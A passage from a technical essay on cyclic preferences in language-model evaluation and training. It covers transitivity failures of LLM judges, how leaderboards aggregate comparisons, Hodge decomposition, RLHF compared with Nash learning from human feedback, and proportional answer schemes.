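Without ties, three verdicts can be intransitive only if they form a cycle, so both judges had cycles on fewer than 3% of instructions. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would have cycles on 25%. Most of the other failures are milder and, like the coffee drinker's, involve ties.

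GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of cycles does not make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relied on other fixed biases, such as favoring long answers, and a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

They also used a finer measure, which can detect inconsistency even when there is no cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for two of the pairs among three contestants determine the log-odds for the third. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

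Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the 20 models' win rates when they averaged over all the instructions, but the rankings still depended on which model was the baseline. Using each model as the baseline in turn gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models had the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two of the rankings.

This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose half the instructions are about coding and half about writing, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly within each half, with these invented scores:

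| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 |
| Baseline 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Baseline 2 | −2 | 2 |

Against baseline 1, X wins 50% of the coding comparisons and 88% of the writing ones, or 69% overall. Y wins 12% and 98%, or 55% overall. Against baseline 2, the overall totals are swapped, so Y ranks above X. The rank changes that Xu and colleagues found are therefore good evidence against giving each model a single number, but not evidence that the judge's preferences are cyclic.

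Full cycles can arise when a leaderboard combines several measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two models was better, much as May's students may have treated intelligence, looks and wealth. It concludes that cycles are widespread when a leaderboard combines accuracy and efficiency. But its test was lenient, because it counted a subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models.

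### Cycles caused by the order of the answers

Language models often favour the answer in a particular position. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle, whatever the answers contain, if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A.

The same bias can also make a judge look more transitive than it is. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had five models compare the options in multiple-choice questions two at a time. GPT-4o preferred the same option in both orders for only 67% of pairs. Its transitivity score was still 89% (random choice scored 59%) because Zhao and colleagues calculated the score separately for each order. If each pair is shown in the order A, B, C, a judge that always picks the first option produces the transitive ranking A, B, C.

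Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's failures of transitivity as a judge by 17% to 44%, compared with using a random order for each comparison. When they used a random order and asked only once, even the overall win rates formed a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

For the three close models in the last row of the first table, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 23 instructions. On 22 of these, at least one of the three verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. On 217 instructions all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and only one of those had a cycle. Xu and colleagues conclude that order is not the only cause of cycles and that the judge's own criteria are partly nontransitive. That may be right, but one cycle in 217 instructions is little evidence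 for it.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict raised the number of instructions with cycles from 23 to 47, although more verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found a similar effect when models compared summaries in sets of five. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of sets without cycles fell from 82.5% to 63.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 94.8% to 74.0% for Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that reasoning may lead the model to apply different standards in different comparisons, which is also how Temkin explains cycles in "better than".

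Newer judges seem to have few cycles once we account for the order in which the texts are shown. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. The share of triples with a cycle was 0.0% for every judge on both collections, though between 4% and 29% of triples failed transitivity in the same way as the coffee drinker's preferences. Counting changed verdicts as ties makes cycles harder to find, because a triple with a tie can't be a cycle, but it is a fair way to treat verdicts that depend on order.

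Other recent figures are higher. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to open questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Close and Sort* (2026) found at least one cycle in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of judges' verdicts, or 35%. The 35% figure is compatible with a very low rate per triple, because a single cycle is enough for a set to count as cyclic. Rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same unit and treat order and ties the same way.

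### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues recommend having the judge compare every pair of models in a round-robin tournament, then fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% |
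| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, corrected for answer length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The Kendall correlation is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. At 82.1%, the rankings order 17 of the 190 pairs differently, and at 86.3%, 13. The round robin therefore reduced the number of disagreements by four, while correcting AlpacaEval for its judge's preference for long answers had already removed 18. The gain from extra opponents is small, and it comes from a single pool of 20 models.

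The full round robin also requires many comparisons, since a twentieth model needs 19 sets instead of one. Xu and colleagues propose a scheme that needs fewer, called Swim, short for Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking. A new model is first compared with a random opponent. After each comparison, the scheme refits the Bradley–Terry scores and pairs the new model with the closest-scoring opponent it has not yet faced. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so the twentieth model needs only five. Swim's agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to that of the full round robin.

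### What one ranking does to a real cycle

A round robin removes the dependence on a single baseline, but the Bradley–Terry fit still forces the results into one ranking. To see what that does to a cycle, suppose the 20 voters from the earlier sections are 20 judges, or 20 instructions, and A, B and C are three models.

The fit chooses scores that make the actual results as probable as possible. At the best scores, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually has. C has 22 wins, B has 21 and A has 17. Solving the equations gives these predictions:

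| Pair | Actual result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| C against B | 8 to 12 | 10.3 to 9.7 |
| B against A | 9 to 11 | 11.3 to 8.7 |
| C against A | 14 to 6 | 11.7 to 8.3 |

The fitted ranking is C, B, A. The model predicts that C beats B slightly more than half the time, although C won only 8 of 20 comparisons. It also predicts that B beats A more often than not, although A won most of their comparisons. The ranking therefore overrules two of the three majorities, while ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule overrule only the weakest one. A reader couldn't tell this from the three scores alone.

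When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, as Borda's count does. It therefore shares that method's weaknesses. It can rank another option above a Condorcet winner, and adding a slightly worse copy of B would move B to the top. A ranking from a round robin doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, but it still depends, more mildly, on which options are included.

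*Close and Sort* measured how far each method's ranking fell short of the one that best fitted the judges' verdicts. On the sets with cycles, the average shortfall was 0.055 for the paper's own method and 0.099 for Borda's count. On the sets without cycles, Schulze's method did better than the paper's. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the final leaderboard depended on both the judge and the aggregation method.

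### Splitting the margins into two parts

The Hodge decomposition measures the cycle that a single ranking leaves out. It splits the margins into a part explained by giving each option a single score and a part made up only of cycles.

The margins around the 20 voters' cycle are 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 14. If the margins were differences between scores, they would add up to zero. Dividing the 14 equally among the three links gives each a cyclic part of 14/3, and the rest of each margin is the rankable part.

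| Pair | Margin | Cyclic part | Rankable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 14/3 | −8/3 |
| B over C | 4 | 14/3 | −2/3 |
| C over A | 8 | 14/3 | 10/3 |

The last column adds up to zero, so scores can reproduce it: 4/3 for C, 2/3 for B and −2 for A. The order is again C, B, A. With more options, a computer finds the scores by least squares, a method known as HodgeRank, which *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out for rankings of language models. It chooses the scores s that minimise

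Σ w(x, y) [v(x, y) − (s(x) − s(y))]²,

where v(x, y) is the margin and w(x, y) is a weight, such as the number of comparisons between x and y. Whatever the scores cannot explain is the cyclic part.

Summed over all pairs, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins, so we can calculate the cyclic share of the total. For the 20 voters, the squared margins sum to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. The cyclic parts contribute 3 × (14/3)² = 65⅓ of that, or 78%. If A had beaten C by 8 instead of losing by 8, the three margins would fit the ranking A, B, C, and the cyclic share would be 1.6%.

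The split also shows which positions in the ranking to distrust. The scores put C ahead of B by 2/3, but the cyclic part favours B by 14/3, so B wins the actual vote. A fitted ranking puts a pair in the wrong order whenever the cyclic part favours the lower-scored option by more than the gap in scores.

But a large cyclic part does not always mean a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B by 10, B beats C by 10, and A beats C by only 2. The cyclic share is 53%, yet a majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C on every pair. The scores give the right order but the wrong margins, since they predict that A beats C by 8 instead of 2.

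A cyclic part can also arise by chance in a small sample. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested for this in human votes from Chatbot Arena. It fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 15,001 of the votes, covering 74 pairs of models, and used the fitted model to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes. The real votes had a larger cyclic share than almost all of the simulated sets (p = 0.008). The votes come from many people asking different questions, so combining them could have created the cyclic part, as in the coding and writing example. Still, it seems that no single score per model fully explains the votes behind the Arena's ranking, which Xu and colleagues used as their standard.

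### How likely is it that a ranking exists?

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) turns the decomposition into a statistical model. The log-odds for each pair are a difference in scores plus a cyclic part, and known features of the pair can explain some of both. The prior pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data clearly support it. The model gives the probability that the true win rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every pair.

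As a much cruder calculation, suppose the 20 voters are a random sample from a large population, treat the three pairs separately, and start with every possible share of support as equally likely. The probability that the population has a cycle is about 52%, which leaves a 48% chance that a consistent ranking exists. With 200 voters and the same proportions, the probability of a cycle rises to about 92%, although the cyclic share is 78% in both cases. A developer therefore needs the cyclic share to measure how badly scores fit, and the probability of a cycle to measure how sure we can be that no consistent ranking exists.

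Okahara and colleagues also point out that with win–loss data, a Bradley–Terry fit does not exactly recover the rankable part, even if every pair meets equally often. For the 20 voters, the error is small. Splitting the log-odds puts C above A by 0.36, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts C above A by 0.34. Okahara and colleagues tested their model in simulations and on two sets of dominance contests between animals, so it is still unclear how well it would work for leaderboards of language models.

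### Cleaning the training data

Other researchers try to make the judge itself more consistent. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove the comparisons that cause cycles before training a judge on them. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 models in both orders, and treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. For each question, their method works in three steps:

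1. Find every group of answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other and back.
2. Within each group, rank the answers by how many comparisons they won, with ties where the numbers are equal.
3. Discard every comparison that disagrees with the new ranking.

This removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on the full data and once on the cleaned data. Averaged over five test sets, the share of answers in nontransitive groups fell from 64.28% with the full data to 50.50% with the cleaned data. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement depended on which comparisons they removed. But agreement with human verdicts rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

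The 64% and the 3% that Xu and colleagues found measure different things. If a judge rates A level with B, B level with C, and A above C, all three answers count towards the 64% as part of a nontransitive group, even though there is no cycle.

*ELSPR* can also discard a lot of information. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each answer has one win, so the new ranking is a three-way tie and *ELSPR* removes all three comparisons. Another approach, which *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces through earlier work on rankings, is to remove as few comparisons as possible. If each comparison is weighted by its margin, this amounts to Kemeny's rule, and for the 20 voters it would remove only A's win over B. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly grades judges by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking,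 with ties allowed.

Liu and colleagues' method, REPAIR, rewrites the comparisons instead of removing them. It gives each item a score equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and generates a new, consistent set of comparisons from the ranking. For the 20 voters, the scores are 0.10 for C, 0.05 for B and −0.15 for A. The new data would therefore teach a judge that C is better than B, although 12 of the 20 voters prefer B, and would contain no record of the disagreement.

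They tested the method on human comparisons of summaries. These were already 98.4% transitive, so they flipped 10% of the labels at random to create noise, then trained Llama-3-8B on the noisy data and on the repaired data:

| Training | Sets of five without a cycle | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| Noisy data | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Repaired data | 95.4% | 70.1% |

The repaired data made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. Random flips are also the easiest case for this kind of method, because the original labels contain a ranking to recover. If the cycles came from real disagreement among annotators, there might be no ranking to recover.

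Consistency could still be useful in itself. A sorting algorithm needs fewer comparisons because it assumes transitivity, so a judge with many cycles may make its ranking less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini produced slightly better sorted rankings than GPT-3.5-Turbo, despite agreeing with people slightly less often, and they attribute this to its greater transitivity. But Mistral-7B was more transitive than either and produced the worst rankings of the five judges they tested this way.

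Brocai and Becker think developers worry too much about such failures. Most occur between texts of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict hardly affects the ranking. In their experiments, Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict when the order was swapped for 78% of pairs of school texts, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two judges' rankings matched the human one about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the judges, consistency on pairs that people rated far apart was the best predictor of accuracy. The link between transitivity and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant, though with only 12 data points the test could have missed a moderate effect.

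### Reporting ties and groups

If near-equal models cause most of the trouble, a leaderboard could leave them unordered. Okahara and colleagues propose two such reports. The first sorts the options into blocks and ranks only the blocks. The second is a diagram that shows which option wins in every pair where the evidence is strong enough, even if the arrows form a cycle. In both, the analyst sets a limit on the expected share of wrong claims. If A, B and C form a clear cycle and each clearly beats D, the first report would put A, B and C in one block above D, and the second would also show the cycle.

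When Xu and colleagues let a judge that reasoned step by step declare ties, the number of instructions on which its verdicts were intransitive rose from 47 to 92, because the judge could now call two answers equal rather than look for a small difference. An analyst who instead declares ties after collecting all the comparisons can make sure the ties are consistent with one another.

Blocks discard only the order within each group, so they are the most accurate of these repairs when the cycle is real. Someone choosing between the three models at the top would have to decide on other grounds, such as price or how well each does at her particular task.

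## Training a language model on cyclic human feedback

A language model has to answer every request, so developers who train one on human comparisons need a method that still produces an answer when the comparisons form a cycle. The standard method gives each answer a single score, which removes the cycle. A newer method, Nash learning, keeps the cycle and trains the model towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats.

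### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages:

1. Developers train the model to imitate good example answers.
2. They ask people which of two answers to the same request is better, and use the results to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model.
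3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first stage.

A policy gives each possible answer to a request a probability. Write μ for the starting policy, π for the trained one and r for the reward. The third stage maximises

(average of r under π) − τ KL(π, μ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/μ) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. τ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model and preserves some variety in the answers. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

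Suppose the 20 voters are the annotators, A, B and C are three answers to one request, and the starting model gives each answer a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit gives C a reward of 0.13, B 0.07 and A −0.20. The trained model then gives the three answers with these probabilities:

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 33% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

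With a weak penalty, the model almost always answers C, although 12 of the 20 annotators prefer B to C. The reward model predicts that C beats B only 51.7% of the time, but optimisation turns that small lead into near certainty. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify minor errors in the reward in this way.

C doesn't have to get the highest reward, though. Halpern and colleagues show that a flexible enough reward model trained on unlimited data ranks answers by their average win rate against the answers that developers sample for comparison. This is a version of Borda's count, and it depends on how often each answer is sampled. Suppose the annotators' preferences stay the same, but half the sampled answers are C and a quarter each are A and B. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, B now has an average win rate of 53.8%, C 52.5% and A 41.3%,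 so B gets the highest reward.

Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single label, the majority's choice. The reward then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. In this cycle each answer wins one, so all three get the same reward and the third stage leaves the starting model unchanged. The same 20 opinions can therefore lead to C, to B or to no change, depending on how developers prepare the data.

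### Does human feedback contain cycles?

Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but they give no figures. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) more carefully treat it as unsettled whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and point out that a group can have a cycle even if none of its members does. Other papers on training methods cite Tversky's study of choices between gambles and May's study of choices between marriage partners. Those studies are weak evidence about how people judge a chatbot's answers.

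In the work on judges, the human comparisons of summaries that Liu and colleagues used were 98.4% transitive, while votes from Chatbot Arena had a larger cyclic part than chance would explain. Neither result shows how often a majority of annotators would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A among answers to the same request.

To detect such a cycle, developers need comparisons of all three pairs, each from enough people to establish a majority. Halpern and colleagues note that feedback covers only a small share of the possible comparisons. A dataset with one comparison per request cannot show a cycle, even if the annotators' majorities would form one on every request. So it is still unknown how often cycles affect training.

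### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers, y and y′, and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Because the preference model gives a number to each pair rather than to each answer, it can represent a cycle. P(π ≻ π′) is the average of this probability when y comes from policy π and y′ from policy π′.

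Nash learning looks for the solution of a game in which one player chooses π and the other chooses π′. The first player tries to maximise

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

and the second tries to minimise it. Each player wants to win more comparisons but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The second penalty has a plus sign because a cost to one player is a gain to the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy.

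Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy. For the 20 voters, the probability that x beats y is 1/2 plus the majority margin divided by 40. A policy therefore wins at least half the time exactly when its expected margin is at least zero, so the solution is the maximal lottery, which chooses A with probability 2/7, B with 4/7 and C with 1/7. Kim, Zhang and colleagues state this equivalence in general in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), and Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues refer to it in the title of *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

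The unpenalised solution therefore has the properties of maximal lotteries, including resistance to near copies. This matters more here than in most elections, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry reward can change just because the sample contains more paraphrases of one answer.

Munos and colleagues compare RLHF and Nash learning using three groups of people, each of which cares about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂, so the majorities form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, RLHF without a penalty always gives y₁. If the shares shift to 36%, 32% and 32%, it always gives y₂. With Nash learning, the same shift only changes the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ from 35%, 35% and 30% to 32%, 32% and 36%.

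### Training one model against itself

It might seem that developers need to train two models to play this game, which takes a lot of memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough. If two players start with the same policy and learn by the same rule, they always receive the same feedback, so their policies never differ. One model can therefore play both sides:

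1. Sample several answers from the current model.
2. Compare them in pairs, using people or a preference model.
3. Reward each answer by its win rate against the others.
4. Adjust the model slightly towards the answers with higher rewards, and repeat.

Unlike in RLHF, an answer's reward changes as the model changes. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C to the 20 annotators equally often. C has the highest average win rate, 53.3%, so the model starts to give C more often. If the model gave only C, B would win 60% of comparisons against it. If it gave only B, A would win 55%, and if it gave only A, C would win 70%. A model that always switched to the answer that beats its current one would go from C to B to A and back to C forever.

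Smaller steps don't necessarily solve this. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling there, although the average of all the policies so far approaches it. Swamy and colleagues' main guarantee applies to this average. To use the average, developers would have to keep many old versions of the model and pick one at random for each answer, which is expensive with large language models.

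Nash-MD, a method from Munos and colleagues, compares the current model's answers with those of a blend of the current and starting policies. They prove that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. After T steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps when τ = 0.1, and after about eight million when τ = 0.01. Training may converge much faster than the bound guarantees, but the proof assumes exact updates, which a large neural network can only approximate.

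Other methods are meant to stop the circling. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proposes an extragradient method, which takes a trial step and uses the feedback at that point to choose the actual step. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply Nash learning to image generators and add a second penalty, for moving far from the previous version of the model.

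### Tests on cycles and tests of general quality

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on cyclic preferences. They combined three groups, each with a consistent ranking of three options, in proportions that created a majority cycle. Training on a reward model usually produced a policy that chose a single option, while self-play came very close to the maximal lottery across a range of proportions.

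In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and each final position lost to any position slightly further round the circle. The best policy is to end up at all angles equally often. The circling problem appeared during training, when the robot's final position swept round in full circles and so matched this policy only on average. Swamy and colleagues did not test language models. When they randomly reversed some comparisons, self-play did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward averages out some of the noise.

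Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text, using another model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Their best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model, while pure self-play won 48.9%. They warn that these figures do not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two approaches relied on different fitted models. The experiment also did not test whether the gain came from handling cycles. It could have come from the choice of opponent, since training against a mixture of mostly the current policy and some of the starting policy worked better than training against either alone. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) suggests that keeping the opponent's answers closer to the original data may be useful in itself.

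The results also contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat the self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat a model averaged over past policies in 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. Chance could explain margins this small.

Nash learning also needs a preference model that can represent cycles at a reasonable cost. A model that reads two answers together can do this, but ranking 100 answers takes 4,950 comparisons. The General Preference Model, by Yifan Zhang and colleagues, reads each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers, v. It then compares two answers with the formula

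s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y),

where the matrix W ensures that swapping x and y flips the sign. The probability that x wins is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

With two numbers per answer, we can picture each answer as a direction on a clock face. An answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A is at 12, B at 4 and C at 8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But no fourth answer D on the clock can beat all three, because the half-turn clockwise from any point contains at most two of them.

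Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more numbers per answer make room for D in some cases, but that for any fixed amount of numbers, some cycle leaves no room. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + (cyclic part).

D can then beat the others by having a high reward, while the cyclic part represents the cycle among A, B and C. This split resembles the Hodge decomposition, but the model learns both parts from data and can apply them to new answers.

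The researchers tested the new model on artificial comparisons in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, at which point the models had learned which answer was best but were still guessing about the cycle. It then rose towards 100%. The new model got through the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer and ended up more accurate. A General Preference Model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle.

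Huang and colleagues also reported gains in general quality. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out the correct or better answer, their new model scored 57.6% when built on Gemma-2B, compared with 56.4% for the General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. Built on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for both of the others. They then used the preference models to train language models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests with answers judged by GPT-4-Turbo, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons, while standard self-play won 42.1% with the General Preference Model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry.

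These gains are hard to credit to better handling of cycles. In round t, the full method gives the reward part a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t. If t counts the rounds of training, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, and in the third and last round the reward part still has almost four times the weight of the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues also found that the learned cyclic part did not meet the condition for being purely cyclic, so it may contain some of the ordinary ranking. The tests on constructed data show that the model can learn cycles, but the other tests show only that it is a somewhat better preference model.

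### What the penalty does to the solution

The maximal lottery is the solution only without the penalty, and developers normally keep the penalty. For the 20 annotators and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| No penalty | 29% | 57% | 14% |

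The penalty weights can't be compared with those in the RLHF table, because rewards and win rates have different scales. With τ = 0.1, the policy is no longer unbeaten, because a model that always answered B would beat it in 52.4% of comparisons. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution of the penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, in which the players favour better options without always choosing the best. The solution also depends on the starting model. An answer that the starting model never gives will keep a probability of zero, however many people prefer it.

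Munos and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that a preference model is more accurate for answers like those in its training data. This seems a good reason to accept some distortion, but the proven properties of maximal lotteries, such as resistance to copies, may not hold exactly for a model trained with the penalty.

### Different answers for different users

A model trained by Nash learning may give different answers to two people who ask the same question. This may be harmless when they ask for a poem, but it is harder to defend when they ask for advice. Swamy and colleagues reply that when no answer suits everyone, a mixture of answers at least avoids leaving the same large group dissatisfied every time.

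However, the mixture does not match answers to the people who want them. The maximal lottery would give the 20 annotators their favourite answer 31% of the time on average, and their least favourite equally often. A model that always answered C would give 40% of them their favourite and 30% their least favourite. If developers know something about a user's preferences, using that knowledge seems better than drawing an answer at random.

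Win rates also don't measure how much people care. If the 12 annotators who prefer B to C barely notice the difference, while the other eight find B useless, B still beats C by 12 to 8. RLHF has the same problem, since it usually starts from the same comparisons and treats a frequent preference as a strong one. Halpern and colleagues credit Nash learning with optimal welfare guarantees. But even the best possible guarantee can allow some loss, and developers cannot tell from comparisons alone that the eight care more.

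A third complaint is that a narrow majority can determine every response. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty always give that answer. If two in every hundred people then switch to preferring the other answer, both methods always give that one instead. The behaviour in Munos and colleagues' example is therefore smooth only as long as no majority reverses.

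### Answers in proportion to their support

Kim and colleagues propose that a model should give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. But the share of people who rank an answer first cannot be determined from pairwise comparisons. If one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair, and their favourites are A and C. Two annotators with the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A also split evenly on every pair, but their favourites are A and B.

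Comparisons do limit how large a share of people can rank an answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so that share cannot exceed the answer's lowest win rate. For the 20 annotators, the limits are 30% for A, 45% for B and 40% for C. They add up to 115%, so Kim and colleagues' rule divides each by 1.15 and gives A 26% of the time, B 39% and C 35%. Because no limit is below the true share of first choices, every answer is sure to get at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of its true share. The true shares here are 30%, 30% and 40%, so A and C get exactly that minimum.

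The rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the three annotators with the ranking C, B, A pretended to prefer A to B, C's probability would rise from 35% to 40%. Under the maximal lottery, the same lie would raise it from 14% to 40%.

But the rule does not always choose a Condorcet winner, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method that always does so can also meet their guarantee. They therefore add a setting that moves gradually from proportional answers to the maximin rule's choice. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons against random recommendations and Nash learning won 77.1%, but both gave some people's favourite film no chance of being recommended. The most proportional setting won only 59.9%, but even the worst-served group's film got 49% of its proportional share on average.

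They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On invented questions about favourite colours, more proportional answers again meant a lower win rate. The trade-off was less clear on ordinary requests, where another model had to sort the answers into groups to measure proportionality.

Proportional answers make sense for questions on which people reasonably differ, such as which film to recommend. They work poorly for questions of fact, because if a tenth of annotators prefer a false answer, a proportional model would give it about a tenth of the time. The guarantee also covers only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second has no guaranteed share of the answers, though the rule may still choose it sometimes.

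### One utility function from contradictory preferences

In *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed combining a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function that an AI system could follow. The agenda starts from partial preferences, which are judgments that the person makes, or would make if asked, about a limited comparison. It weights each one by how strongly the person holds it, then raises or lowers these weights according to the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about status.

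As a simplified example, suppose she prefers A to B with a weight of 2, B to C with a weight of 4, and C to A with a weight of 8. Each judgment adds its weight to the score of the option she prefers and subtracts it from the score of the other. C then scores 8 − 4 = 4, B scores 4 − 2 = 2, and A scores 2 − 8 = −6. The procedure puts C first and overrules her preference for B over C, as Borda's count does for the 20 voters. But if she sees her preference for C over A as a passing craving and reduces its weight to 3, B scores 2, A and C both score −1, and B comes first.

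This approach uses information that neither RLHF nor Nash learning gets from simple comparisons. An AI system that always followed the resulting function would also be safe from money pumps. Armstrong accepts that different ways of combining the preferences would give different functions, and he aims for an adequate function rather than a uniquely correct one.

Raheja and Pochhi object that RLHF discards information about how options relate to each other when it turns comparisons into scores. For example, one number per act cannot record regret, because regret depends on the act the person rejected. Armstrong could reply that the utility function can cover whole outcomes, including any regret, but doing so would remove the cycle by redescribing the options.

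Halpern and colleagues object that a single score fixes trade-offs between competing values without showing how the method made them. This seems the more serious problem for Armstrong's approach. In the example, C comes first if the weight of her preference for C over A is above 6, and B comes first if the weight is below 6, but few people could say how strong a preference is that precisely.

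## Do language models have cyclic preferences of their own?

If you ask a trained language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, it usually picks one. Researchers can ask about many pairs and check whether the answers fit a ranking. In this section, "the model prefers A to B" means only that it picks A more often than B, whatever the reason.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

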